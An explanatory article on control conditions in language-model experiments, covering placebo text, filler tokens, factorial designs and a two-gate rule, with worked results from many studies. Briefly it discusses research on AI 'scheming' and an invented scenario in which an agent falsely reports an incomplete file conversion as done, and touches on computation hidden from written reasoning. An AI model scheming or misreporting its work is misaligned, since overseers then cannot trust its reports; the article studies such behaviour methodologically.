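# Controls for extra compute, extra context and more helpful prompts in AI behaviour experiments

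## Why one comparison cannot show what caused a change in behaviour

Controls for extra compute, extra context and more helpful prompts are test conditions that help experimenters find out what caused a change in an AI system's behaviour. Researchers typically run a language model with and without some addition, such as a document, an instruction or a round of self-criticism, and attribute the difference to the feature they are studying. But the addition often also gives the model more computation, more text to read or a clearer statement of the task, and any of these can change the result. A control gives the model the same extra computation, text or clarity without the feature being studied.

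A small experiment shows most of the problem. Wasserman and Beauchemin (2026), in *Right Tool, Right Job*, describe an entry to BabyLM, a recurring challenge to train language models on limited amounts of text, with a maximum of 100 million words in its main track. They trained the model only on French but also tested it on English tasks, placing a block of vocabulary rules that paired French words with English ones before each English item. Scores seemed to rise by 5 to 9 points on BoolQ, RTE and MNLI. BoolQ asks yes-or-no questions about a passage, while RTE and MNLI ask whether one sentence follows from another. The obvious explanation was that the model had used the rules to apply what it had learned in French to English.

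The researchers then reran the test with four arms, or conditions, and kept the French wording of the answers the same in all of them. Accuracy, in per cent, was as follows.

| Text placed before each item | BoolQ | RTE | MNLI | Mean | Gain over no text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.2 | 54.0 | 32.2 | 43.8 | |
| Relevant French–English pairs | 49.2 | 54.0 | 35.2 | 46.1 | +2.33 |
| The same number of unrelated pairs | 50.0 | 54.0 | 35.2 | 46.4 | +2.60 |
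| English words paired with themselves | 48.2 | 54.0 | 34.0 | 45.4 | +1.60 |

This exposed two confounds. The first was the answer template, the fixed wording in which the model had to reply. The original comparison set an English template without rules against a French template with rules, so it changed the language of the answers along with the prompt. With the template held fixed, the average gain shrank to 2.33 points. The second confound was in the rules themselves. Unrelated pairs helped as much as relevant ones, and even tautologies produced a gain, so the translations were not what raised the scores.

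Almost any prefix might push a weak model slightly further towards the more common answer, so even useless text could raise its score. The test took the model's most probable permitted word as its answer, and Wasserman and Beauchemin conclude that at this scale such scores mostly reflect the model's bias towards some of those words. On BoolQ, the right answer is "yes" for 62.2 per cent of the validation items, so a program that always replied "oui" would have beaten all four arms.

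The evidence is limited. RTE scores did not change in any arm, so differences in the averages depend on only two tasks, and the whole gap between relevant and unrelated pairs comes from 0.8 points on BoolQ. The researchers give no error margins for these figures and say they devised the test after the fact. The results are enough to justify withdrawing the claim about vocabulary, but they do not prove that relevant rules have exactly zero effect.

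### "It works" and "it works for this reason"

An intervention works if results are better with it than without it. A comparison with a plain baseline can show this, provided that nothing else differs. (The original BabyLM comparison did not meet this condition, because the template changed too.) A claim about mechanism is that one particular feature of the intervention produced the change. If so, removing only that feature would make the change disappear. A plain baseline cannot test this because it removes the whole intervention at once.

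Someone who only wants two more points on a benchmark may not need to know which feature produced them, but someone who wants to predict a new case does. A larger and better dictionary should help the French model more if the model really used the vocabulary, but not if any prefix would have worked as well. The explanation matters even more when the supposed cause is a trait of the system. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) compares research on AI "scheming", the covert pursuit of aims that a system's developers do not share, with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language, and objects that studies of scheming often lack hypotheses and control conditions. The paper questions what can be concluded from these experiments, but it does not claim that scheming is impossible or even unlikely in future models, and it credits some of the work with good practice.

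A treatment, meaning the version of the experiment that contains the feature said to cause the behaviour, always changes several things at once. For example, an instruction to check a draft answer for mistakes may well prompt something that could fairly be called reflection, but it also gives the model a second attempt, shows it the first attempt again, and suggests that the first attempt was wrong.

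### What else comes in the bundle

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It produces each token with a forward pass, which is one run of calculation through all its layers. Each pass uses the text in the context window, which is the text the model can take into account, and the new token is added to that text before the next pass. A model that writes two hundred tokens before its answer therefore makes two hundred more passes than one that answers immediately. Tokens in the prompt also require calculation, whether or not they carry information.

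*Extra computation* is the rival explanation that the model did better, or differently, because the treatment gave it more computation, through more tokens, attempts, calls or, where the experiment involves training, training steps. Settings that control how much a model reasons can substantially change the same model's results. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports one model's scores on a benchmark of unfamiliar interactive puzzles. On the organisation's standard harness (the prompts, limits and code around the model), the score rose from 17.5 per cent at low reasoning effort to 62.7 per cent at the maximum. With reasoning effort set to "none", the model scored 35.2 per cent, twice its score at low effort, and the run cost nearly twice as much as the one at maximum effort. A setting's label is therefore a poor guide to how much computation a run used, and a higher effort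 setting does not always produce a higher score.

The *extra context* explanation is that the change came from having more text in the window. The text may contain useful facts, or its length or format alone may change the behaviour, as appears to have happened with the tautologies in the BabyLM test. ARC Prize also ran GPT-6 Astra on a harness that preserved the model's reasoning between requests and condensed long histories, and it scored between 96.7 and 99.9 per cent at every effort setting. Context and computation can also move in opposite directions. OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* reports that condensing the history raised the score of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, while the model wrote fewer tokens.

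A *more helpful prompt* is the explanation that the added words made the request clearer, showed what form the answer should take, or revealed which behaviour the experimenter was looking for. Wording alone can have large effects, and the best early evidence comes from a 2022 paper by Wei, Wang and colleagues. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* defines a chain of thought as a series of intermediate steps in ordinary language that lead to the final answer. The researchers elicited such steps by putting worked examples in the prompt. In one, a man has five tennis balls and buys two cans of three, and the written reasoning says that two cans of three make six and that five and six make eleven. Given a new question, the model then wrote out steps of the same kind. Several of the researchers independently wrote the reasoning for the examples. On a task of tracking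 whether a coin is still heads up after a series of people have or have not flipped it, the model scored 99.6 per cent with one researcher's examples and 71.4 per cent with another's, compared with about 50 per cent with ordinary prompting. The 71.4 per cent score also varied by some 11 points with the order of the examples. On another task, reversing a list of five items, two of the researchers could not write a prompt that worked, while a third wrote one that let the model solve the task perfectly.

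These explanations overlap. For example, writing a chain of thought gives the model extra computation, and the written text then gives it extra context. This is one reason why a single control seldom shows what caused a change in behaviour.

### Matched controls and placebo text

A matched control is an arm that shares everything with the treatment except the feature said to matter. When the treatment adds text, the control usually adds placebo text, which has the same form or length but lacks that feature. The unrelated word pairs in the BabyLM study are an example. *Do LLM-Generated Skills Make Better AI Data Scientists?* (2026) uses a more elaborate placebo. It tests "skills", which are files of written guidance that a model receives before a task. Its control files contain no data science and instead explain how to arrange a shared office-supply station. They are coherent, they have steps,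 examples and reference notes like the real ones, and their token counts are within 1 per cent of the originals.

The treatment's result minus the matched control's result is the content effect. It fits into a simple identity:

treatment − baseline = (treatment − matched control) + (matched control − baseline)

For the French model, the equation is 2.33 = −0.27 + 2.60. The plain comparison gives only the total, 2.33, which would be the same if the two terms on the right were swapped.

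Medicine has dealt with this problem for longer than AI research has. A drug trial's placebo imitates the treatment but omits the supposed active ingredient. Physiotherapy and counselling have many parts and no inert equivalent, so for such therapies Hohenschurz-Schmidt, Vase and colleagues (2023), in *Recommendations for the development, implementation, and reporting of control interventions*, advise a control that copies as many components as possible apart from those under study. They distinguish such controls from waiting lists and no-treatment groups. The plain baseline in an AI experiment is comparable to a waiting list. According to *When a Placebo Is Not a Placebo*, waiting lists make psychotherapy look more effective than it is and cannot identify which component caused the improvement, while active controls, which give the comparison group some form of attention or activity, yield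 smaller effects. *Appropriate controls for digital therapeutic clinical trials* also links less stringent controls with larger effects.

Even an active control can leave out something that matters. *The Pervasive Problem With Placebos in Psychology* argues that researchers can attribute a difference between groups to the treatment only if both groups expected to improve equally, and that almost no psychological studies ensure this. A language model may have nothing like a patient's hope of recovery, but a prompt can still hint at the answer the experimenter wants. Control instructions about office supplies do not contain that hint, even if they are the same length as the prompt being tested.

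Such controls do not always eliminate the effect. *On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026) gave models the first token of the correct answer to open-ended questions, which raised accuracy by 12.7 to 20.8 points. A generic opening phrase, which tests whether any opening would help by putting the model into the right format, changed accuracy by less than a point in either direction. A plausible but wrong first token, which narrows the possible answers in the same way as the correct one, lowered accuracy by 7 to 15 points. The gain therefore depended on the content of the correct token. The wrong token also shows why the design should keep the plain baseline, because a harmful control makes the treatment look better than it is, and only a comparison with the baseline reveals the harm.

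### Taking the bundle apart

An early example of such controls in language model research comes from the chain-of-thought study by Wei and colleagues. They found that including worked reasoning in the prompt raised the score of LaMDA, a Google model with 137 billion parameters, from 6.5 to 14.3 per cent on a set of school mathematics problems. To test whether the reasoning caused the improvement, they ran an ablation, a test that removes or replaces one part of a method, with a separate condition for each of several other possible explanations.

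To test the effect of extra computation, the researchers had the model write a row of dots before its answer, one for each character in the equation that solves the problem. The score was 6.4. To test whether the worked examples merely called up relevant knowledge, they moved the reasoning after the answer, so that it could not contribute to the answer. The score was 6.1. This second test is the neater control because the prompt keeps the same reasoning and changes only its position. A third test asked for the equation alone and scored 5.4. The researchers concluded that writing out the steps in language was useful for reasons beyond extra computation or recall of knowledge.

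The result is well supported for that model and those problems, with two reservations. First, an equation is usually much shorter than the reasoning that leads to it. In the tennis-ball problem, the equation has about a dozen characters and the explanation has about twenty words, so the dots probably gave the model less additional computation than the treatment did. Second, the evidence that ordinary language matters is weaker on easier problems. On ASDiv, another collection of word problems, the equation alone produced 5.8 of the 6.5 points that the full chain of thought added. Later studies of such filler tokens, including *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024), examined the role of computation again.

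In the same data, one control lowered the score. On SayCan, a robot planning task, ordinary prompting scored 80.8 per cent, dots 74.2 and chain of thought 91.7. Compared with dots alone, chain of thought would seem to add 17.5 points, but it improved on ordinary prompting by only 10.9.

Researchers can also test the parts of a treatment separately during training. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) concerns language-model agents that practised predicting target strings alongside their main training. In other work, this kind of exercise is credited with teaching an agent how its world behaves. The agents scored 49.5 per cent without the exercise and 69.3 per cent when they practised on the true strings. Extra training passes without the exercise gave 48.9 per cent, so the extra computation did not cause the gain. Practice on bare, irrelevant words gave 61.5 per cent, and practice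 on strings with the right format but the wrong content gave 73.4 to 76.0 per cent. Comparing the true strings with the baseline alone would have shown a gain of almost 20 points, which researchers could have taken as evidence that the agents had learned about their world.

The sizes of these steps differed between the scores taken during training and the formal evaluation, and the study warns that they cannot simply be added together. In both sets of scores, however, extra computation stayed level with the baseline and format-bearing placebos scored higher than bare words. Hohenschurz-Schmidt and colleagues similarly warn that the components of a therapy may strengthen or weaken one another. Subtracting a control from a treatment therefore measures what the content adds when combined with the rest of the bundle, which may differ from what it would do alone. When several controls are available,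 researchers must also decide which one to subtract. *Form, Not Content?* (2026), a study of small models that repair their own code, credits content only when the treatment beats every control.

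## Writing down what each explanation predicts

Requiring a treatment to beat every control is only useful if the controls cover the likely explanations. Researchers can check this before running the experiment. They list everything the treatment changes, consider how each change could explain the result by itself, and write down what each explanation predicts for each arm. They then look for an arm in which the explanations predict different results.

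In *Strong Inference*, the best-known statement of this logic, Platt (1964) argued that some sciences advance faster than others because their researchers habitually devise several hypotheses and then an experiment whose possible outcomes would each exclude at least one of them. They then repeat the procedure with the remaining hypotheses. One of his examples is benzene, whose carbon atoms form a ring. If the bonds around the ring alternate between two kinds, there should be five different compounds with two atoms substituted on the ring, but if the bonds are all equivalent, there should be three, which is the number chemists found.

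Platt took the practice of working with several hypotheses from the geologist T. C. Chamberlin, who warned that people who have only one explanation become attached to it and start making the facts fit. This is a risk in research on AI behaviour, where an experiment often begins because someone already has a mechanism in mind. Platt also suggested asking which hypothesis an experiment disproves. When a treatment beats a plain baseline, the result disproves only the hypothesis that the treatment does nothing.

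Platt's procedure does not depend on his history of science or his idealised picture of the fields he admired, both of which critics have objected to. A more serious difficulty is that his best examples have yes-or-no answers, while experiments on language models usually produce rates that vary from run to run. Several explanations may also each be partly right. So it is easier to show that a feature does not explain all of an effect than to show that it contributes nothing.

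### An invented example

Suppose that an agent, a language model that can use software tools, has to convert twelve data files and then write a report. Two of the files are damaged, so it can convert only ten. The outcome of interest is whether the report falsely claims that the whole task is complete. A researcher suspects that agents report more honestly when they know that people depend on what they write, and compares three arms:

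- The *plain prompt* describes the task and asks for a report.
- The *people prompt* adds a paragraph explaining that the night staff will rely on the report and will not look at the files themselves. The paragraph also asks for an accurate account of what the agent did.
- The *care prompt* adds a paragraph of the same length with the same request for accuracy. Instead of the night staff, it describes the folders that hold the files, and it mentions nobody.

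The people paragraph tells the agent who will use the report, asks for accuracy, lengthens the prompt and gives the model more tokens to process. The last two changes lead to the same predictions here, so they can share a row in the table below. The entries show how false claims should change compared with the plain prompt. The final column is for a fourth arm, which the researcher may add later.

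| Explanation | Care paragraph | People paragraph | Neutral paragraph |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent knows that people rely on the report | No change | Fewer | No change |
| The prompt asks for accuracy | Fewer | Fewer, by the same amount | No change |
| The prompt contains more text to process | Fewer | Fewer, by the same amount | Fewer, by the same amount |
| The paragraph has no effect | No change | No change | No change |

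Suppose the people paragraph reduces false claims and the care paragraph does not. This result counts against both the request for accuracy and the extra text as explanations, because either should have reduced false claims in the care arm too. A closely matched control can therefore test several rival explanations at once.

Suppose that both paragraphs reduce false claims equally. Mentioning people was then probably unnecessary, but the researcher still does not know whether the request or the extra text caused the change. Both explanations predict the same results in the first three arms, so running those arms many more times would not show which one is correct.

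It would help to add a neutral paragraph, as long as the other two, that only describes the folders and how the files are named, and asks for nothing. This paragraph should have no effect if the request for accuracy matters, and should work as well as the others if any extra text is enough. A fall at each step, from plain to neutral to care to people, would suggest that all three features contribute. The results could still be misleading, because a description of the folders might prompt the agent to look at the files again.

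Writing the table also shows which rival explanations the design does not test. For example, the people paragraph might lead the agent to reason for longer before it writes the report. The added paragraphs are equally long, but the agent's reasoning may not be, so the researcher cannot fill in a row for this explanation without measuring the thinking tokens, which a model generates as reasoning before its final answer. If only the people paragraph lengthens the reasoning, the extra-computation explanation predicts the same results as the researcher's preferred explanation.

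The table gives only the direction of each predicted difference. How large a difference must be to count as "fewer" depends on the number of runs and on a decision rule that the researcher should fix beforehand.

### The two-gate rule

The researcher in this example needs the people paragraph to do better than both the plain prompt and the care paragraph. In *Form, Not Content?*, Mehmet İşcan made these requirements into a formal rule with two gates. The arm with the real content must first beat the baseline and then beat each of its placebos, all by margins fixed in advance. If it fails the first gate, there is no established effect to explain. If it passes the first but fails the second, İşcan attributes the result to the intervention's form rather than its content. The first gate also guards against a harmful placebo, like the row of dots on the robot planning task in the chain-of-thought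 study.

İşcan used the rule to test self-repair, in which a model tries again after its program has failed. Developers often give the model information about the error, and İşcan wanted to know whether the model uses it. The main experiments used a coding model with 1.5 billion parameters, very small by current standards, on 40 tasks with a history of failed attempts. The model generated four programs per task in each arm, and a task counted as solved if at least one passed the public tests, which were used for this first screening.

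The first experiment put the error information in the prompt. The second used it to train an adapter, a small set of extra weights added to a model whose original weights stay fixed. The adapter was trained on 1,964 examples from 236 other tasks. İşcan also trained a placebo adapter on the same examples, with the error information shuffled between tasks. The numbers of tasks solved, out of 40, were as follows.

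| Arm | Information in the prompt | Information in an adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Real error information | 10 | 8 |
| Error information from other tasks | 8 | 10 |
| Same layout without error information | 12 | not run |
| Baseline | 7 | 8 |

In the prompt experiment, the model solved three more tasks with real information than at baseline. This was just enough to pass the first gate, but a difference of that size could easily arise by chance (p = 0.23). Without placebos, a researcher might have reported a promising result. The second gate required a lead of five tasks over each placebo, but the model solved two more tasks with the placebo that had no error information than with the real information. The trained adapter failed its first gate, which required a lead of four tasks.

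İşcan checked that the adapter was in use by switching it off, which restored the original model's output exactly. The baseline in the prompt experiment is harder to interpret. İşcan calls it free of intervention but also describes it as the same prompt-writing controller without its updates during the run. In the first gate, İşcan may therefore have compared two versions of the treatment, which would make the three-task lead a poor measure of the whole treatment's effect.

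A placebo can also be too weak. In an early pilot, İşcan's placebo prompt accidentally left out the programming task as well as the error information. A prompt with the real error information would easily have outperformed it, because a model can hardly solve a problem it has not seen. İşcan noticed the mistake and restored the task before the main run. Researchers can quickly catch such errors by reading a few complete control prompts exactly as the model will receive them.

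These results do not show that real error information is equivalent to a placebo. The adapter and its baseline each solved eight tasks, including four that the other did not. The statistical test uses only the tasks on which two arms differ. With eight such tasks, one arm would have to solve at least seven for a one-sided test to reach the usual 5 per cent threshold. The prompt arm with real information and its placebo differed on only six tasks, so one arm would have had to solve all six. İşcan planned the experiments to detect differences of four or five tasks, so a smaller benefit could easily have gone unnoticed. Showing that two arms are practically the same requires an equivalence test, which checks whether the difference is smaller than a margin fixed in advance, and İşcan did not run one. The arms also differed on too few tasks for the placebos' numerical lead to show that they were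 better.

The findings are also narrow, because they come from one author, one small set of difficult tasks and a model far weaker than those most programmers use. The public tests are another weakness, because a program can pass them and still be wrong. İşcan planned to use a second, hidden set of tests only if the treatment passed both gates, so nobody knows how many of these solutions were correct. An earlier experiment, reported in *Falsification, Not Exposure* (İşcan, 2026), used both sets. A baseline with no feedback solved 42 tasks on the public tests, while a prompt with feedback solved 35. When the programs also had to pass the hidden tests, each solved 26.

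The two-gate rule is deliberately cautious. It makes researchers less likely to credit content with an effect it did not cause, but more likely to miss a small real one, especially when content has to outperform several placebos by a wide margin. If a result fails the second gate, the experiment has not established a content effect. Showing that form caused the improvement requires a separate comparison between the placebo and a fully untreated baseline.

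### Crossing two features

A factorial design tests whether one feature's effect depends on another by including every combination of the two. If each feature is either present or absent, this gives four arms.

Four of the five main arms in İşcan's earlier experiment can be read this way. The experiment used three models with between 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters and covered 290 model-task pairs in which all eight previous programs had failed. Before a new attempt, the prompt could show the model its failed code, facts about up to six of the tests that code had failed, both, or neither. Each arm again had four attempts. The numbers of pairs solved on both the public and hidden tests were as follows.

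| | Failed code absent | Failed code shown |
|---|---|---|
| Test facts absent | 26 | 8 |
| Test facts shown | 15 | 26 |

When the prompt showed the failed code, adding the facts raised the number solved from 8 to 26. Without the code, adding the facts lowered it from 26 to 15. The effect of the facts therefore depended on the other feature, which statisticians call an interaction. Its size is the difference between the two effects:

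(26 − 8) − (15 − 26) = 18 + 11 = 29

Averaging the two effects would suggest that the facts helped with 3.5 more tasks, a figure that describes neither situation.

When the prompt showed the failed code, adding test facts more than tripled the models' success, but this only matched the baseline, in which the models tried again without any feedback. The most likely interpretation is that seeing the failed code made the models do worse and the facts made up for it. An experimenter who always showed the failed code would have concluded that test facts more than triple a model's success, and adding a placebo would not have revealed the mistake. In the fifth arm, İşcan kept the failed code and replaced the facts with the same number of generic reminders, and the models solved only 11 tasks, clearly fewer than with the real facts. The advantage over the placebo is itself uncertain, because it changed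 direction in a separate sample of 60 pairings.

The grid's two columns also differ in more than whether the prompt shows failed code. Every prompt with failed code included an instruction to write a corrected and different solution, and the prompts without code did not. İşcan later ran another arm with the instruction but no code and found no clear difference (a net three tasks, p = 0.36), which does not prove that the instruction had no effect. Showing the code also made the average prompt about three times as long, from roughly 400 to 1,300 characters. The harm could have come from the code's content or from the added length, and a better grid would have put placebo text of equal length in the cells without code.

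The invented example has three of the four arms of a factorial design with two features, the request for accuracy and the mention of people. The neutral paragraph has neither, the care paragraph has only the request, and the people paragraph has both. The missing fourth arm would be a paragraph of equal length that mentions the night staff but does not ask for accuracy.

Whether the researcher needs this arm depends on the claim. If the claim is that adding a mention of people to a request for accuracy reduces false claims further, comparing the people and care paragraphs is enough. If the claim is that agents report more honestly whenever they know that people rely on them, the mention should also reduce false claims on its own, which only this arm can test. The night staff may matter only because they give the agent a reason to take the request seriously. False claims would then fall when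 the paragraph contains both the mention and the request, but stay at the neutral rate when it mentions people without making the request.

Each feature added to a full grid doubles the number of arms, so three features require eight. Interactions are also harder to measure than simple differences, because the calculation combines four uncertain rates instead of two. If the rates are about equally uncertain, measuring an interaction as precisely as a difference between two arms takes roughly twice as many runs per arm. A full grid is therefore most useful when the competing explanations make different predictions about whether one feature's effect depends on another feature.

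## Controlling for computation with tokens that carry no information

The table for the invented example put longer text and extra computation in the same row because a paragraph of ordinary words adds both. Filler tokens can partly separate them. These are tokens, such as dots or a counting sequence, that an experimenter places in the prompt or before the answer. They carry no information about the task, but the model still has to process them. If filler produces the same change as the treatment, the treatment's words were probably unnecessary. If filler changes nothing, the result is harder to interpret, because some models can use filler for computation and others apparently cannot.

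### How a row of dots can add computation

Most language models are transformers, which process text through a stack of layers. Each token occupies a position, and the model calculates a set of numbers, called activations, for every position at every layer. A mechanism called attention lets the model use the activations at earlier positions when it calculates those at later ones.

Suppose a prompt contains a question, then ten dots, then the point where the answer begins. In the lower layers, the dot positions can attend to the question. In the layers above, each can compute a different part of the solution. Further up, the position that produces the answer can attend to their results. Without the dots, the model has fewer positions for this computation.

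*Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024) describes how filler tokens could help a model with a task called 3SUM. The model has to decide whether a list contains three items that add up to zero when it adds each column of digits separately and keeps only the last digit of each sum. In the list 01, 10, 73, 27, the last three items qualify because both of their columns add up to 10. Four items form six pairs, so with six dots the model can add one pair at each dot in a single layer and look for a matching third item in the next layer. At the final position, the model then only has to check whether any dot's position holds a match.

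Dots cannot replace every kind of computation. The model processes them side by side through the same layers, so they add room for parallel work but do not allow a longer chain of dependent steps. When a model writes out its reasoning, it can feed a result from the top layers back in as a new token and build on it in another full pass through the layers.

*Let's Think Dot by Dot* also gives a formal version of this limit. A transformer that reads *n* tokens can do no more than a circuit with constant depth and size polynomial in *n*. Adding a polynomial number of filler tokens makes the circuit larger, but its size is still polynomial in *n* and its depth is still constant. A long enough chain of thought can exceed this limit, so two hundred dots are not equivalent to two hundred tokens of written reasoning, although both add two hundred positions.

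The position of the filler can serve as a control because causal attention lets each token use information only from itself and earlier tokens. If the dots come before the question, the computation at their positions cannot depend on it. Moving the same dots from after the question to before it also leaves the prompt length unchanged. The gain should survive the move if it comes from a longer prompt or the presence of odd symbols, and disappear if it comes from extra computation on the question.

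### From no gain to a clear one

The row of dots in Wei and colleagues' 2022 study did not help LaMDA. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) ran a larger experiment in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, replacing the written reasoning of a 175-billion-parameter model with dots on eight multiple-choice tests. For each question, they tried many lengths of dots, up to the length of the longest of 100 sampled chains of thought. The dots did not raise accuracy on any test and slightly lowered it on some.

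Lanham and colleagues inferred that extra computation alone does not explain why written reasoning helps. Most of the support comes from AQuA, a set of algebra problems on which reasoning raised accuracy by 15 points. On the other seven tests, reasoning changed accuracy by less than 5 points in either direction, so there was little benefit for the dots to reproduce.

A model may fail to use dots because its architecture rules it out or because it never learned how. *Let's Think Dot by Dot* tested these explanations by training transformers with 34 million parameters on 3SUM. With dots they reached 100 per cent accuracy. Without dots they did badly, even after five times as many training steps. But the models learned to use dots only when the training data also contained chains of thought that split the problem into parallel parts. Chains in which each step depended on earlier results, as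 in ordinary reasoning, were not enough. The architecture therefore allowed the models to use dots, but there was little reason to expect ordinary training to teach them how.

In December 2025, Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, reported that some recent models could benefit from filler without special training. He gave Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model, mathematics problems and made it answer without writing any reasoning. It solved about 45 per cent of them. When he added the numbers from 1 to 300 after each problem, it solved about 51 per cent. Repeating the problem several times gave a similar gain.

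Greenblatt's prompt also told the model that filler tokens would follow, to give it "extra space to process the problem". This announcement might have improved the answers by itself, by suggesting that the problem needed care. Greenblatt therefore tested the remaining combinations of announcement and filler, including the announcement without filler. The percentages of problems solved in this factorial design were as follows.

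| | No filler | Numbers from 1 to 300 |
|---|---|---|
| No announcement | 45.2 | 50.4 |
| Announcement | 45.8 | 51.1 |

The filler added 5.2 points without the announcement and 5.3 with it, while the announcement added only 0.6 or 0.7. The score was also 51.1 when the prompt called the numbers "distractor tokens". The gain therefore came from the tokens and not from the prompt's description of them, although the figures have no error margins.

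One of the four arms requires telling the model something false. An experimenter can avoid this by telling the model in every prompt that filler will follow with a certain probability, and then adding filler at random with that probability.

### Which filler helps, and where

Two studies from 2026 tested filler on more models. *Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, 2026) mainly used DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, two large models with public weights. Filler helped most on systems of equations with nonsense variable names. In one problem, *bec* is 50, *cad* is twice *bec* minus 21, and the model has to give twice *cad* minus 29 without writing any steps. Filler raised DeepSeek V3's accuracy from 31.1 to 61.0 per cent, and Kimi K2's from 18.4 to 36.4 per cent on a slightly easier version. It helped much less on other tasks. When DeepSeek V3 had to add the atomic numbers of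 two elements, its accuracy rose only from 21.1 to 24.1 per cent.

Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026), in *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, compared 13 models and 17 kinds of filler, with 1,000 problems per task. The gains varied by model and task. Counting from 1 to 100 raised Opus 4.5's score by 11.2 points on nested arithmetic and 10.0 on multiplying four-digit numbers. DeepSeek V3.2 gained 7.3 points on multiplication but nothing on nested arithmetic, and GLM-5 showed no significant gain on either.

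Both studies moved the filler to test whether its position mattered. Brauer and colleagues found no gain on their tasks from filler before the question. Baherwani and colleagues tested Opus 4.5 with the word "pause" repeated as filler and obtained these percentage accuracies.

| Filler | Multiplication | Arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71.8 | 45.8 |
| After the question, announced | 80.7 | 52.5 |
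| After the question, unannounced | 80.8 | 51.7 |
| Before the question | 73.4 | 44.2 |

The result from the unannounced arm is consistent with Greenblatt's finding that the announcement hardly matters. Compared with no filler, filler before the question raised the score by 1.6 points on one task and lowered it by 1.6 points on the other. The study calls its error margins 95 per cent intervals, but for 1,000 problems the margins in these rows are the size of one standard error. The 1.6-point differences could easily be chance, but the gains of 6 to 9 points from filler after the question probably are not.

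The two studies differ more on whether the kind of filler matters. If filler only added positions, all kinds of equal length should help about equally. Brauer and colleagues found roughly this when the task was to add a number to a known numerical fact. Dots, numbers in order and the alphabet all raised DeepSeek V3's accuracy from 54 to about 72 per cent, although scrambled sequences gave about 10 points less.

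Baherwani and colleagues found that the kind of filler mattered much more, and that its effect depended on the rest of the prompt. Random numbers and the digits of pi lowered the accuracy of Qwen3-235B, another open model, on multiplication when the prompt contained no solved examples, but raised it when the prompt contained ten. On a task of counting variables in code, animal names helped this model much more than Fibonacci numbers. Fifty tokens of animal names followed by fifty of Fibonacci numbers kept most of the benefit, while the reverse order did worse than Fibonacci numbers alone.

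### Does filler work on the question?

Filler helps only when it comes after the question, which suggests that the model uses it to work on the question. To look for this computation inside the models, Brauer and colleagues decoded the activations at the dots into words and numbers. For sums of two atomic numbers, they found the first number in the early dots, the second in later ones, and the total just before the answer.

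They then tested whether the answer depended on these activations. They took pairs of questions that added the same number to different facts, and copied the stored activations at the dots from the first question's run into the second's. With 100 dots, this raised the first question's answer from about 96th to about 11th place in the model's ranking of possible next tokens for the second question. In 13 per cent of pairs, the model answered the second question with the first question's answer.

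This is good evidence that the positions of the dots hold information about the question and that the answer depends on it. It does not show how much of the gain in accuracy comes from this information. The dots also divert attention from the question. At one middle layer, 15.8 per cent of the attention from the answer's position went to the question without filler, and only 3 to 4 per cent with it. If the model gets information about the question through the dots, its answers will depend on them whether or not they improve accuracy.

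In a test by Baherwani and colleagues, a counting sequence raised Qwen3-235B's accuracy on multiplication without solved examples from 57.3 to 60.9 per cent. Accuracy was still 60.7 per cent when the researchers blocked the filler tokens from attending to anything earlier in the prompt, including the question. The model could not have used the filler tokens to work on the question, so the researchers suggest that the filler may instead have changed how attention was distributed or where the tokens stood in the sequence. *Meaningless Tokens, Meaningful Gains* (2025) proposes a related explanation, in which meaningless tokens shift the activations of the meaningful ones and make important information easier to use. Its method of adjusting activations directly also improved performance.

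These findings are compatible. Filler placed before the question can't attend to it, but that filler is also no longer between the question and the answer. Blocking attention leaves the filler in place, so it better isolates whether the model uses filler to process the question. The studies also used different models and tasks, and the gain that survived blocking was 3.4 points, compared with 30 on the equations. The model may use filler to process the equations, while in the other study filler may only rearrange attention. Blocking attention in DeepSeek V3 while it solves the equations would test this directly.

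### Repeating the problem

Repeating the problem also adds tokens without adding facts, but it is not neutral filler. A token cannot attend to later tokens, so when a list comes before the question about it, the model processes the list without access to the question. In a second copy of the prompt, every token can attend to the entire first copy, including the question.

Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2025), in *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs*, tested the effect of repeating the prompt on seven models that had to answer without reasoning. They made 70 comparisons and counted a win or loss when a difference reached p < 0.1. Repetition won 47 and lost none, whereas chance would produce three or four of each. Fourteen of the comparisons came from two tasks that the researchers had designed to show the benefit. On one of these, finding the 25th name in a list of 50, repetition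 raised a small Gemini model's accuracy from 21.3 to 97.3 per cent.

Leviathan and colleagues also padded the prompt with dots to the same length as the repeated version, and this did not improve performance, so the content of the second copy mattered for these models. It may not matter for Opus 4.5, since Greenblatt found similar gains from counting and repetition. The models in the padding test were older and may not have been able to use filler, and they were told to ignore the dots.

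Restating the question may also help within written reasoning. *Echoes as Anchors* (2026) reports that putting a restatement of the question back into failed solutions raised accuracy by 7.9 to 10.4 points for two reasoning models on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, but did not help a base model without reasoning training. In the study by Leviathan and colleagues, however, repeating the prompt made little difference when models were asked to think step by step, with five wins, one loss and 22 ties.

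Many treatments repeat the problem as a side effect. For example, a request for self-criticism often shows the model the problem again. Such an experiment needs an arm that only repeats the problem, because filler dots may not reproduce the benefit of reading it twice.

### Longer reasoning with the same content

Researchers can also use filler to test whether a long explanation helps because of its content or its length. Wang and Reid (2026), in *Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?*, gave six models GSM8K problems with part of a correct solution already written. The concise version averaged 19 words, and a fuller version of the same steps averaged 139. For a third version, they added fluent but irrelevant text to the concise one, bringing the average to 119 words.

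The irrelevant text changed accuracy by between −2.5 and +4.9 points compared with the concise version. The fuller solution beat the irrelevant text on every model, by 2.1 to 24.7 points. For Mistral-7B, the model with the largest differences, the total splits as follows:

29.6 = 24.7 + 4.9

Most of the fuller solution's advantage came from its content, but about a sixth came from text that contained no reasoning. For Qwen3-32B, the irrelevant text did harm, so the fuller solution's advantage of 4.6 was a gain of 7.1 from its content minus a loss of 2.5 from the irrelevant text. Comparing the fuller solution only with the irrelevant text would have overstated its benefit by more than half.

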